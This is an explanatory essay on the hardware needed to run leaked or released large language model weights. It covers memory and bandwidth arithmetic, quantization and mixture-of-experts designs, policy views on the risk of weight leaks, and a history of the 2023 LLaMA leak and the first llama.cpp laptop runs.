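# How quickly leaked and released large model weights became runnable on modest hardware

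## What running a language model asks of a computer

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, during training. Anyone who has the file and matching code can run the model on their own machine, without an internet connection and without asking the developer. The hardware required matters to people who work on AI security and policy because it determines how many others can use the weights once they are leaked or released.

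The two most discussed cases are Meta's LLaMA models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Someone leaked the LLaMA weights in March 2023, and about a week later hobbyists had one of the models running on a laptop. DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in early 2025, and people were soon running it on home servers and Macs. Two estimates that can be done by hand, one of the memory a model needs and one of the speed it can reach, explain a good part of what happened in both cases.

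### Why running costs so much less than training

Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter when the model runs and roughly six when it trains. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that the two operations are one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model.

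Training therefore takes only about three times as much computation per token as running the model, but it involves far more tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 2.788 million processor-hours, or about eight weeks on a cluster of 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs). The same amount of computation could generate about 44 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Similarly, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, while the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single GPU.

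### How much memory the weights take

The first estimate is a multiplication:

memory for weights in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB of memory, more than nearly any home computer has. At 4 bits per weight it takes 35 GB, and *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a LLaMA model of this size at 4 bits runs on a GPU with 40 GB.

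Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 is called quantization, and it works by rounding. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. Suppose the weights in a small block all lie between −0.8 and 0.7. The program can divide that range into sixteen levels, 0.1 apart, and store only the number of the level nearest each weight, so that 0.234 becomes 0.2. It also stores one scale for the block, which it uses later to rebuild the approximate weights. Every weight ends up slightly wrong, and the model loses some accuracy, though how much has to be measured.

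The scales also take up space. If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, each 4-bit weight effectively takes up 4.5 bits, and many formats also keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The formula therefore gives too low a size when it uses the nominal 4 bits. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists a 27-billion-parameter model at 55.6 GB in full, close to the predicted 54, and at 16.8 GB in a "4-bit" version, where the formula predicts 13.5. Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAIC*, a paper from the memory maker SK hynix, put a trillion-parameter model at 562.5 GB in a 4-bit format, against a predicted 500. Adding an eighth to a quarter to the formula's result is a fair allowance.

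A running model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again, so the cache grows with the length of the text, at a rate that depends on the model's design. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, 328 KB for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, whose designers compress the cache. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that comes to about 52, 33 and 7 GB. The Qwen model's cache would then be nearly as large as its weights at 4 bits. The cache can also be quantized. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) gives 15.75 GB for one user of the 405-billion model at 64,000 tokens, about half of what Zhao and colleagues' figure implies, which is consistent with storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16.

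### How fast the model can write

The second estimate is a division:

upper limit on tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from memory per second, limits how fast a model can write because the model produces one token at a time, each depending on the last. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a blog post by the developer of a fast program for running models, explains that the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for each token. Its fast caches hold only tens of megabytes, so hardly any of the weights remain there for the next token and the processor must fetch them again. It does just two operations with each number it fetches. A gaming graphics card such as the RTX 4090 can do about 82 operations for every byte it reads, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

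The 70-billion model is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token. An ordinary memory speed is 400 GB per second (RedShark News lists 410 GB/s for a 2025 Mac Studio at $1,999). At 16 bits, a machine with that speed has to read 140 GB per token, so it can write at most about 3 tokens per second. At 4 bits, it reads 35 GB per token and can write at most about 11 tokens per second. Both speeds assume that the model fits in memory, but at 16 bits it would not fit on that line of Mac Studio, which stopped at 128 GB.

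The rule also explains why small computers did better than many people expected. To account for the success of llama.cpp, the program behind the early laptop runs, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared an A100, a data-centre GPU, with a MacBook's M2 chip (reposted in Willison, 2023). The A100 has around 200 times the computing power but only about 20 times the bandwidth. For a single user, the laptop should therefore be about 20 times slower, which can still be usable.

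*LLM inference speed of light* reports speeds of about 90% of the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model on the RTX 4090, and about 65% on a MacBook Air's main processor. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four GPUs. The slowest card, an L4 with 300 GB/s, reached 81% of its limit in the best case, while the H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27% on the same task. Part of the difference comes from a fixed delay each time the main processor hands the GPU a small job, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the job itself is quick. Removing most of that delay made the H100 about 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, so a large part of the H100's shortfall must have other causes. This is mildly good news for home use, since the estimate holds best on the slower memory that people own.

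Chen also found that a smaller file does not guarantee a faster model. The L4 took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, and 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds with three different 4-bit methods. Only the last came near the fourfold speedup expected from the arithmetic, because its software suited that card.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

DeepSeek-R1 is faster than the 70-billion-parameter model, despite having almost ten times as many parameters, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Each of its main layers holds many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small routing step scores the experts for each token, and the model uses only those with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V3, and so in R1, each token goes to eight chosen experts and to one shared expert that serves every token. Of the 671 billion total parameters, 37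 billion are active for any one token.

The other 634 billion parameters must still be in memory. The next token may use different experts, and nobody knows in advance which, as EXO Labs points out in *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster*. The memory needed therefore depends on total parameters, and the speed on active parameters. The table applies both estimates to a machine with a bandwidth of 400 GB/s, assuming it has enough memory.

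| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Read per token | Upper limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 140 GB | 2.9 |
| Dense, 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 35 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (37 active) | 16 | 1,342 GB | 74 GB | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (37 active) | 4 | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | 22 |

EXO Labs, which makes software for joining several computers into one, ran the comparison on eight Mac minis with a total of 512 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V3 generated 5.4 tokens per second, and the dense Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters generated 3.9. DeepSeek-V3 was faster, as predicted, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than the 1.9 that active parameters alone would give.

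Such a model suits a computer with a great deal of moderately fast memory. In a conventional desktop, the graphics card has its own fast memory, but usually not much, and whatever does not fit has to sit in the much slower main memory. The RTX 4090 has a memory bandwidth of about 1,000 GB/s, compared with 67 GB/s for a good desktop processor. Apple's Macs have unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. Apple (2026) offers up to 512 GB of it in a Mac Studio, at 1.2 TB/s. R1 at 4 bits would fit in that, with an upper limit of about 65 tokens per second. NVIDIA's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, two small computers sold for AI work at home or in the office, also use unified memory, but Ha and colleagues list only 128 GB for each, at 273 and 256 GB/s.

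### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The discussion of speed so far applies to generation, when the model writes its output. Before that, the model has to read its input, a phase called prompt processing. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the processor can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens before fetching the next. This makes computing power the limit rather than memory speed.

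*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes both cases with one formula, the roofline model. A chip's operations per second cannot exceed either its peak computing power or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs per byte read. The number of operations per byte is only about 1 when generating text for one user at 16 bits. In prompt processing, it rises roughly with the length of the prompt.

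One machine can be faster at processing the prompt while another is faster at writing the answer. Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, cites EXO Labs' figures of 100 trillion operations per second and 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the DGX Spark, and 26 trillion and 819 GB/s for a Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip. Processing an 8,000-token prompt with the dense 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 quadrillion operations, which at full power would take the Spark 11 seconds and the Mac 43. When writing the answer at 4 bits, the Mac can produce up to 23 tokens per second and the Spark no more than 8. EXO Labs connected the two machines, processed the prompt on the Spark and generated the answer on the Mac, and reported a 2.8-fold speedup on a small model.

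*SPAD* (2025), a study of chips specialised for one phase or the other, found two exceptions. Very short prompts depend more on memory bandwidth, and generation shifts towards computing power when a machine serves many requests together. Data centres rely on the second exception. They read the weights once to advance dozens of users' answers by a token each, which keeps their expensive processors busy. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a setup guide for a widely used server program, has eight H200 data-centre GPUs as its default for the model. That configuration serves many users at once, so it is a poor indication of what one person needs.

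A single user can get some of the same benefit. Some models come with a mechanism that needs little computation to guess several tokens ahead, and the full model then checks all the guesses in one pass over its weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) got about 72% more speed this way on a DGX Spark. The method doesn't raise the limit on passes over the weights, but it lets a pass yield more than one token.

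### Three senses of "hardware floor"

The least hardware on which a model can run, its hardware floor, depends on what the run is for.

To produce any output, however slowly, a computer must at least store the model's weights somewhere it can read them, even if only on a disk.

In a conversation, a model should produce its answer about as fast as a person reads. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through five or six tokens a second, but the published thresholds are higher and differ from each other. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek call about 20 tokens per second more than sufficient for personal use, while Ha and colleagues at SK hynix treat 50 as the threshold for a smooth exchange. Each company had some reason to prefer its own number, because DeepSeek was arguing that its models suit personal machines and SK hynix was proposing a new kind of memory for them.

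Sustained work, such as programming with a model that reads files and calls tools, places still greater demands on the computer. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user has to wait for all of it. On his own machines, Willison got 15 to 30 tokens per second from a dense 27-billion-parameter model in a 17 GB file, which would be fast enough for a chat. But one drawing took 21 minutes because the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of result, and he judged the wait not worth it. At one token every three seconds, the same drawing would have taken 21 hours.

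Using a model for work often involves long inputs. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) tests prompts of 65,536 tokens because programming agents often need them. On the M3 Ultra, a dense 70-billion-parameter model would take about six minutes to read a prompt that long before it started writing. With the models it tested, Apple found the newer M5 Ultra up to 4.6 times faster at reading the prompt and 1.6 times faster at writing.

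## Three views of how low the hardware floor lies

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what follows when a large model's weights get out. On the low-floor view, the weights are the main barrier, because the hardware needed to run the model soon drops to what individuals own. On the high-floor view, running a large model at home is only a demonstration, and useful work with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, needs data-centre hardware. On the moving-floor view, the minimum hardware changes with model design, software and the price of memory.

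Most of the people discussed here were writing about a company's strategy, the security of AI developers or chip design, and hardly any set out to defend one of these views. Several made narrower claims about hardware than the labels suggest.

### The low-floor view

In early 2023, running a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, usually required several data-centre GPUs costing $8,000 or more each. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) wrote that he had expected to wait "a few more years" before he could run a model of that class on his own hardware. (Stable Diffusion is an image generator that people had been running at home since August 2022.) But within a day of llama.cpp's first release, he had LLaMA working on his laptop, first the 7-billion-parameter version and then the 13-billion-parameter one.

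Willison's laptop ran Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, which he put in the same class as GPT-3 because Meta had reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. By the formula for memory, GPT-3 takes 350 GB at 16 bits, while the file on his laptop took just under 8 GB, about 44 times less. The model's smaller size accounts for a factor of about 13 and quantization for a little over 3. Most of the drop that surprised him had therefore happened before the leak, when Meta trained a fairly small model on a very large amount of text. Someone who stole GPT-3's weights would still have needed about 88 GB of memory to hold them at 4 bits, more than almost any laptop had.

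Willison thought the run mattered because companies such as OpenAI had kept their best models on their own servers, which gave them some control over how people used them. He called this "a thin layer of defence" against uses such as spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation, and thought it was now gone. He expected LLaMA itself to end up as mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence, which ruled out commercial use. He also recorded two runs that other people made over the next two days. A Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory took about 10 seconds per token and a Pixel 6 phone took 26 seconds, both too slow for a conversation.

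*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, May 2023) reproduces a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that open-source developers would overtake Google and OpenAI. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad verified that the memo was genuine but noted that it gave only one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

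According to the memo, the barrier to training and experimenting had dropped to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". This refers to adapting a model, which takes more computation than running one. The method used, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights W, it learns two smaller matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,500, or 256 times fewer. The memo also says that these corrections cost about $100 each to make and that people could share them separately from Meta's weights.

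The author also doubted that large models were worth the trouble, and argued that many quick improvements to a small model would eventually outweigh its disadvantage in size. Google should therefore, in the author's view, pay more attention to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The author called tight control over how people used the company's models "a fiction", since anyone with bad intentions could use a free one instead. The author's evidence included a comparison between ChatGPT and Koala, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, in which users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

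These preferences measure whether people like a chatbot's answers, which is a weaker test than whether it can do the same work. The advice on size also proved a poor guide, since less than two years later hobbyists were trying to run a 671-billion-parameter model. The memo is evidence of a low floor only for small models, and its author would have seen little reason to run a large one at home. The author reported 5 tokens per second on a Pixel 6, about 130 times faster than the run Willison had recorded on the same kind of phone seven weeks earlier. But the author didn't name the model, so better software may explain only part of the difference.

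Writers on policy reached the low-floor view differently, starting from the fact that nobody can take back a copied file. Soon after the LLaMA leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea (The Verge, 2023, *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*). In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*). These remarks are about access and misuse, and don't address what a person needs to run the downloaded file.

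In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) answer the objection that few people have the skill and computing power to run and modify a highly capable model by replying that more and more people have the skills and that computation is getting cheaper. The program for running a model doesn't have to leak with the weights, because other developers can easily write one or have a chatbot do it. For Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, they estimate a training cost of $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while the two A100s needed to run it on a small scale rent for about $4 an hour. At that rate, even the lower training cost would pay for 48 years of continuous use.

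Seger and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to run a model on a very large scale, which they concede takes a great deal of computation. Someone who wants to disrupt critical infrastructure might need the model to find just one serious vulnerability.

RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, applies similar reasoning to stolen models in a report that draws on interviews with 32 experts. To reproduce a frontier model, an attacker would need the developer's data, methods and computing power, but the weights already contain the result of all three. With the weights in hand, the report's authors consider unrestricted abuse "eminently feasible", subject to two conditions. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the attacker might be able to infer from them. The attacker also needs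 computing power, at an estimated cost of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (The report converts this to $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.)

Neither group priced a machine that a person might own, so the floor for home hardware remains unmeasured. Seger and colleagues used the rent of data-centre GPUs, and a price per token like RAND's is easiest to reach on a server that handles many requests together. This helps their case in one respect, since a person who can rent doesn't have to buy anything, but a renter has to deal with a provider, who might notice what the machine is doing.

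The two groups also differ on how easily weights can be copied and shared. Seger and colleagues expected frequent leaks because weight files were usually smaller than 256 GB and people could share them without a trace. RAND considered frontier models whose weights reach terabytes, and expected them to keep growing, which would make theft easier to detect or prevent. Larger models are also harder to run, so RAND's argument gives some support to the high-floor view.

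### The high-floor view

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from a change in how developers improve their models. For years they mainly used more computation in training. With o1, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in September 2024, they could also get better results by using more inference compute, the computation used to run a model, on each answer. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can help as much as using three to ten times as much computation in the main phase of training, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

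If training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times more computation per answer, a thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. For anyone who uses the model at scale, those payments make up most of the total, so the weights are worth less to the thief than if the same ability had come from training alone. Ord similarly concludes that open releases would become less valuable to users and less of a worry as a way of spreading dangerous capabilities.

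Ord does not apply this argument to home computers, but it extends to them easily. At 10 tokens per second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes less than two minutes. If the model has to write 100 times as much reasoning to perform at its best, the same answer takes nearly three hours, or three and a half days at one token every three seconds. A home user with the same weights as the developer therefore gets either worse performance or much slower answers.

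Ord had made the case more strongly in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which Forethought published. He wrote there of "reducing" the value of securing weights, but by October he had changed this to "somewhat reducing" and added an exception. A thief who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining information needed to get hold of chemical or biological weapons, can use a lot of computation on each. Extra computation would bring more models up to the necessary level, so this kind of misuse might become easier.

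Ord's claim concerns the cost of using advanced models at scale, and he does not say that they can run only in data centres. He expects the shift to reduce the need for very large single data centres, because developers can spread the work of running a model over many sites more easily than the work of training it.

*Scaling inference*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the high-floor view. Its author, who admitted to writing fast and being far from an expert, expected the new reasoning models to be small for their ability and so easier to steal, "but harder to do anything with unless you are very wealthy". OpenAI's o3, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 for a single task on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. A terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to pay for much output. The author also noted that the cost of running models was falling about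 tenfold a year. At that rate, the $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years, so the expense would protect a new model only temporarily.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, also emphasises computing power, but for countries and companies rather than individuals. He defended the title's claim in a podcast episode, *China’s catching up to US AI… Here’s why it won’t matter*, much of which was about why computing power matters and why the United States has more of it. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that leading AI companies have to divide their computing power between research and deployment, so more for one means less for the other. The reader objected that research teams work within budgets set in advance.

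Heim's subject suggests the best argument for a high floor, which is that modest hardware can run very few copies of a model. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. A person with a home server can run one copy, probably slowly. The weights alone don't bring that person close to the model developer's capacity for tasks that depend on the amount of work done, such as running a company's software development or a large fraud. The difference may not matter much for a single hard question.

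### The moving-floor view

Zhao and colleagues link the hardware a person needs to the model's design. They consider mixture-of-experts models particularly suitable for people who run a model only for themselves. Their example is DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion for each token. They write that it reaches nearly 20 tokens per second, or even twice that, on personal computers with AI chips, while a dense model of similar ability, with about 70 billion parameters, stays below 10.

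The estimates for speed and memory largely support this. At 4 bits, V2 reads about 10.5 GB per token and the dense model 35 GB. A small computer with a memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s, such as AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, could therefore generate at most about 24 tokens per second with V2 and 7 with the dense model. But V2's weights take 118 GB by the formula, and adding an eighth for scales and sensitive parts brings them to about 133 GB, more than the computer's 128 GB. The dense model needs only about 40 GB. Such a design therefore lowers the floor only if bandwidth is harder to buy than memory.

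Software can also lower the floor. Zhao and colleagues report that the program KTransformers runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer graphics card. At 4 bits per weight, that speed requires reading around 370 GB of weights per second, more than five times what a good desktop processor can manage. The server is therefore modest compared with a data centre, but it is not an ordinary home computer.

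The same engineers give reasons to expect the floor to rise. They write that language models' memory needs have been growing by more than 1,000% a year, or more than elevenfold, while the capacity of high-speed memory has typically grown by less than 50%. DeepSeek's models grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.8 from V2 to V3. Zhao and colleagues also expect reasoning models to need increasing computing power, which is Ord's starting point too. They present their design choices, such as storing numbers in 8 bits and compressing the key-value cache, as ways to reduce these demands.

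*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an eightfold reduction every two years. But this rate compares newer models with older ones at the same level of performance, and existing models don't shrink. R1 still has 671 billion parameters, and it takes up less memory only if someone stores them in fewer bits or leaves some out.

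The hardware needed for a given level of ability can therefore fall quickly while the hardware needed for a given model hardly changes. Willison's laptop is mainly an example of the first, since the improvement came mostly from Meta's small model. People who run R1 at home are testing how little hardware a particular model needs, and so is anyone who steals a closed model and wants to use only that model.

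### Where the views meet and where they part

The views differ less on small-scale misuse. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker might need only a few runs, and the exception Ord made in October 2025 is nearly the same point. They can both be right about their main cases because the total cost depends on how many answers someone needs. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, an answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning costs 50 cents, and a million such answers cost $500,000. Ord's argument therefore matters for someone who wants to run a rival service, but not for an attacker who needs ten answers, which would cost $5.

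None of the three groups offers a way to recall weights once people have copied them. The enthusiasts of 2023 also recognized that not every run was useful. The Google memo, for example, described the Raspberry Pi as too slow to be practical because it had to keep moving the weights in and out of memory.

The views differ first on how quickly hardware requirements fall once weights are available. Willison and the memo's author saw them fall within days, but for models that Meta had already made small. Their experience doesn't show how long it would take for a model fifty times larger, or whether software could do it at all without cheaper memory.

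Compression is a second source of disagreement, though the writers who put the floor low mostly passed over it. Willison's phrase "GPT-3 class" relied on benchmark results for the model as Meta had trained it, but he was running a 4-bit copy. Rounding the weights solves much of the memory problem if the model loses little ability, but if the loss is large, those results may overstate what a home user's copy can do.

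The 20 tokens per second that Zhao and colleagues find satisfactory on home hardware may be comfortable for conversation. Ord's argument suggests that this speed could still be too slow for difficult work if a model has to reason for a long time before it gives a good answer.

Open releases may not show how easily a stolen model could be run. RAND cites the LLaMA leak as a case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and Seger and colleagues expect leaked weights to be as usable as released ones. But DeepSeek explained its design publicly, and its engineers were pleased to see other people's software run the model on cheap servers. Someone who steals a closed model may have to work out the architecture, write the software and find enough memory without that help.

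The last disagreement is about whether the floor is falling or rising. Better algorithms lower it for any fixed level of ability, while larger models and longer reasoning raise it for the best current model. Writers who think the floor is low can point to a model that has last year's abilities and runs on this year's laptop, and those who think it is high can point to a new model that no laptop can run at a useful speed.

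## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the first laptop runs

Willison first ran a LLaMA model on his laptop on the evening of 10 March 2023, two weeks after Meta announced the models and about a week after their weights leaked. That speed is the best evidence for the low-floor view. How far it applies to other models depends on how much of the work people had finished before the leak.

### How the weights got out

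Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and Meta wanted researchers without large computing clusters to be able to study them. It published the code, but people had to apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case among applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, and wrote that it restricted access to prevent misuse.

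This arrangement lasted about six days. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the 7B and 65B models on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, at around 9:45 pm Indian time on a Thursday, which was 2 March. (A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from each other, without relying on a single server.) The Verge gives the date as 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still 2 March in Europe and America when the post went up. The Analytics India Magazine account seems more reliable because it gives an hour. The Verge may have meant the following day, when the link reached Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

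Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by opening a pull request. On 3 March someone opened one titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which would have added the torrent to Meta's instructions. It included the address of Meta's application form, apparently as a joke at the company's expense.

The independent AI researcher Shawn Presser, who published his interview with The Verge as shawwn (2023), describes how the files spread from there. The torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the parts that had already arrived and found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. It supplied the files at 220 MB per second, enough to download all four models in about 18 minutes. He told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then started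 on a replacement, and 90 minutes later he had a full copy on a storage service that does not charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people then got the weights from him.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved researcher, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person from the link. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still considered its way of releasing models a good balance between responsibility and openness. It also sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. The AI model host Hugging Face removed some in early March, and GitHub took down a download script on 21 March, but the torrent remained available.

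### The first runs on gaming computers

The first home users got LLaMA running within two or three days of the leak, and none used a laptop. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a post from 4 March by a user who had loaded the 7B model into about 22 GB of graphics memory, which then required an expensive card. People then applied bitsandbytes, an existing library that stores weights in fewer bits, and Analytics India Magazine reports that this let the model run on a single RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. Someone else ran the 7B model on a desktop's main processor, a Ryzen 7900X, at several words per second.

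With llama.cpp, many more machines could run the model. Willison (2026) has since written that llama.cpp made it possible to run a language model on consumer hardware, which slightly overstates its role, given these runs. Meta's code relied on PyTorch, the usual software for AI research, on an extension for spreading a model over several GPUs, and on CUDA, which works only with NVIDIA's chips. A MacBook has no NVIDIA chip, so Meta's code would not run as published on most of the laptops that programmers owned, however much memory they had.

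### What Georgi Gerganov built

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, put the first files of llama.cpp online at 8:56 pm on 10 March. Its description, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, gives the main goal as running the model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. Gerganov wrote the program in plain C and C++, with no other packages to install. It ran on the main processor and used the instructions in Apple's chips for doing arithmetic on many numbers at once. Users needed one command to convert Meta's files to the program's format, another to compress them to 4 bits and a third to start the model. Gerganov added that he had "hacked" the program "in an evening" and had no idea whether it worked correctly.

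An early version of the same description included a warning that llama.cpp's text started coherently but typically became incoherent after 30 to 40 tokens. A version from later that night omits the warning and shows a run of 512 tokens. Both versions print the model's settings, which differ only in the one that controls how the program encodes each token's position. It changed from 64 to 128, the value that follows from Meta's design (4,096 dimensions divided among 32 parts). A mistake in that setting would explain why the text went wrong as it got longer. Someone who tried the program a few hours too early could have blamed the model or the compression for a fault in the code.

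The later run took 61 milliseconds per token, or about 16 tokens per second, comfortably faster than reading speed. Because each token requires one pass over the weights, the processor was reading about 69 GB per second. A good desktop processor has about that much memory bandwidth, so the run did not need unusual hardware.

### One block of weights by hand

The 4-bit format is simple enough to work through by hand. *llama.cpp の Q4_0 とか Q4_1 って何?*, a Japanese note by uint256_t on the program's formats, quotes a description of the first version. The program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a 32-bit scale for each block and a 4-bit whole number for each weight. It rebuilds each weight by multiplying its whole number by the block's scale.

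Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.070. The program divides this by 7, which gives a scale of 0.010, and then divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds the result. Four of the 32 weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Rebuilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.070 |
| 0.034 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.030 |
| −0.048 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.050 |
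| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

No weight is off by more than 0.005, which is half a step. Each block holds only 32 weights because one large weight reduces the precision of all the others in its block. If the largest weight in this block were 0.70, the scale would be 0.10 and the other three weights in the table would become zero.

The block takes 32 × 4 bits for the weights and 32 bits for the scale, a total of 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight it would take 512 bits, so the format makes the model 3.2 times smaller. The model that Meta calls 7B has 6.7 billion parameters, which take up 6.7 billion × 5 ÷ 8 = 4.2 billion bytes. The program logged this as 4,017 MB, counting 1,048,576 bytes per megabyte. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 8.1 billion bytes, or 7.6 GB counted the same way, which fits Willison's "just under 8GB".

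Later versions store the scale in 16 bits, which lowers the average to 4.5 bits per weight. According to a table in Debian's copy of the program's documentation, the 7B model running on four processor threads took 127 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 55 milliseconds in this 4-bit format.

### From a MacBook to a telephone

Willison's laptop was a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, several times what he needed. He started with the 7B model because Meta supplied the bigger ones in pieces that Gerganov had not yet figured out how to join. The program could join them by the next morning. Ars Technica ran the 7B model on a much cheaper machine, a MacBook Air with Apple's M1 chip, according to its report quoted in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*. The reporter found the speed reasonable and the results very impressive for such a computer, though below what people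 expected from ChatGPT.

By 12 March the program also supported the processors in ordinary Windows and Linux computers. That day Artem Andreenko showed the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer that hobbyists use for small projects, and on 13 March Anish Thite had it running on a Pixel 6 phone. Willison's account gives speeds of 10 seconds per token on the Pi and 26 on the phone, so a 100-word answer would take roughly 22 minutes on the Pi and an hour on the phone. The Pi had 4 GB of memory, but according to its log the program needed about 4.5 GB, including half a gigabyte for the key-value cache for 512 tokens. With another gigabyte or two, the Pi would probably have run the model much faster.

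People often remember these two runs, but they met only the weakest of the three meanings of a hardware floor, which is producing any output. The MacBook runs met the second because they were fast enough for a conversation, though speed alone does not show whether the model could hold one.

### What was ready before the leak

Gerganov could write llama.cpp in an evening because he had already done most of the work. He had written ggml, a library for the underlying arithmetic, and released whisper.cpp, a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. He mainly had to implement LLaMA's design using ggml and add the compression. Meta had made the design easier to implement by publishing its code and a paper that explained it.

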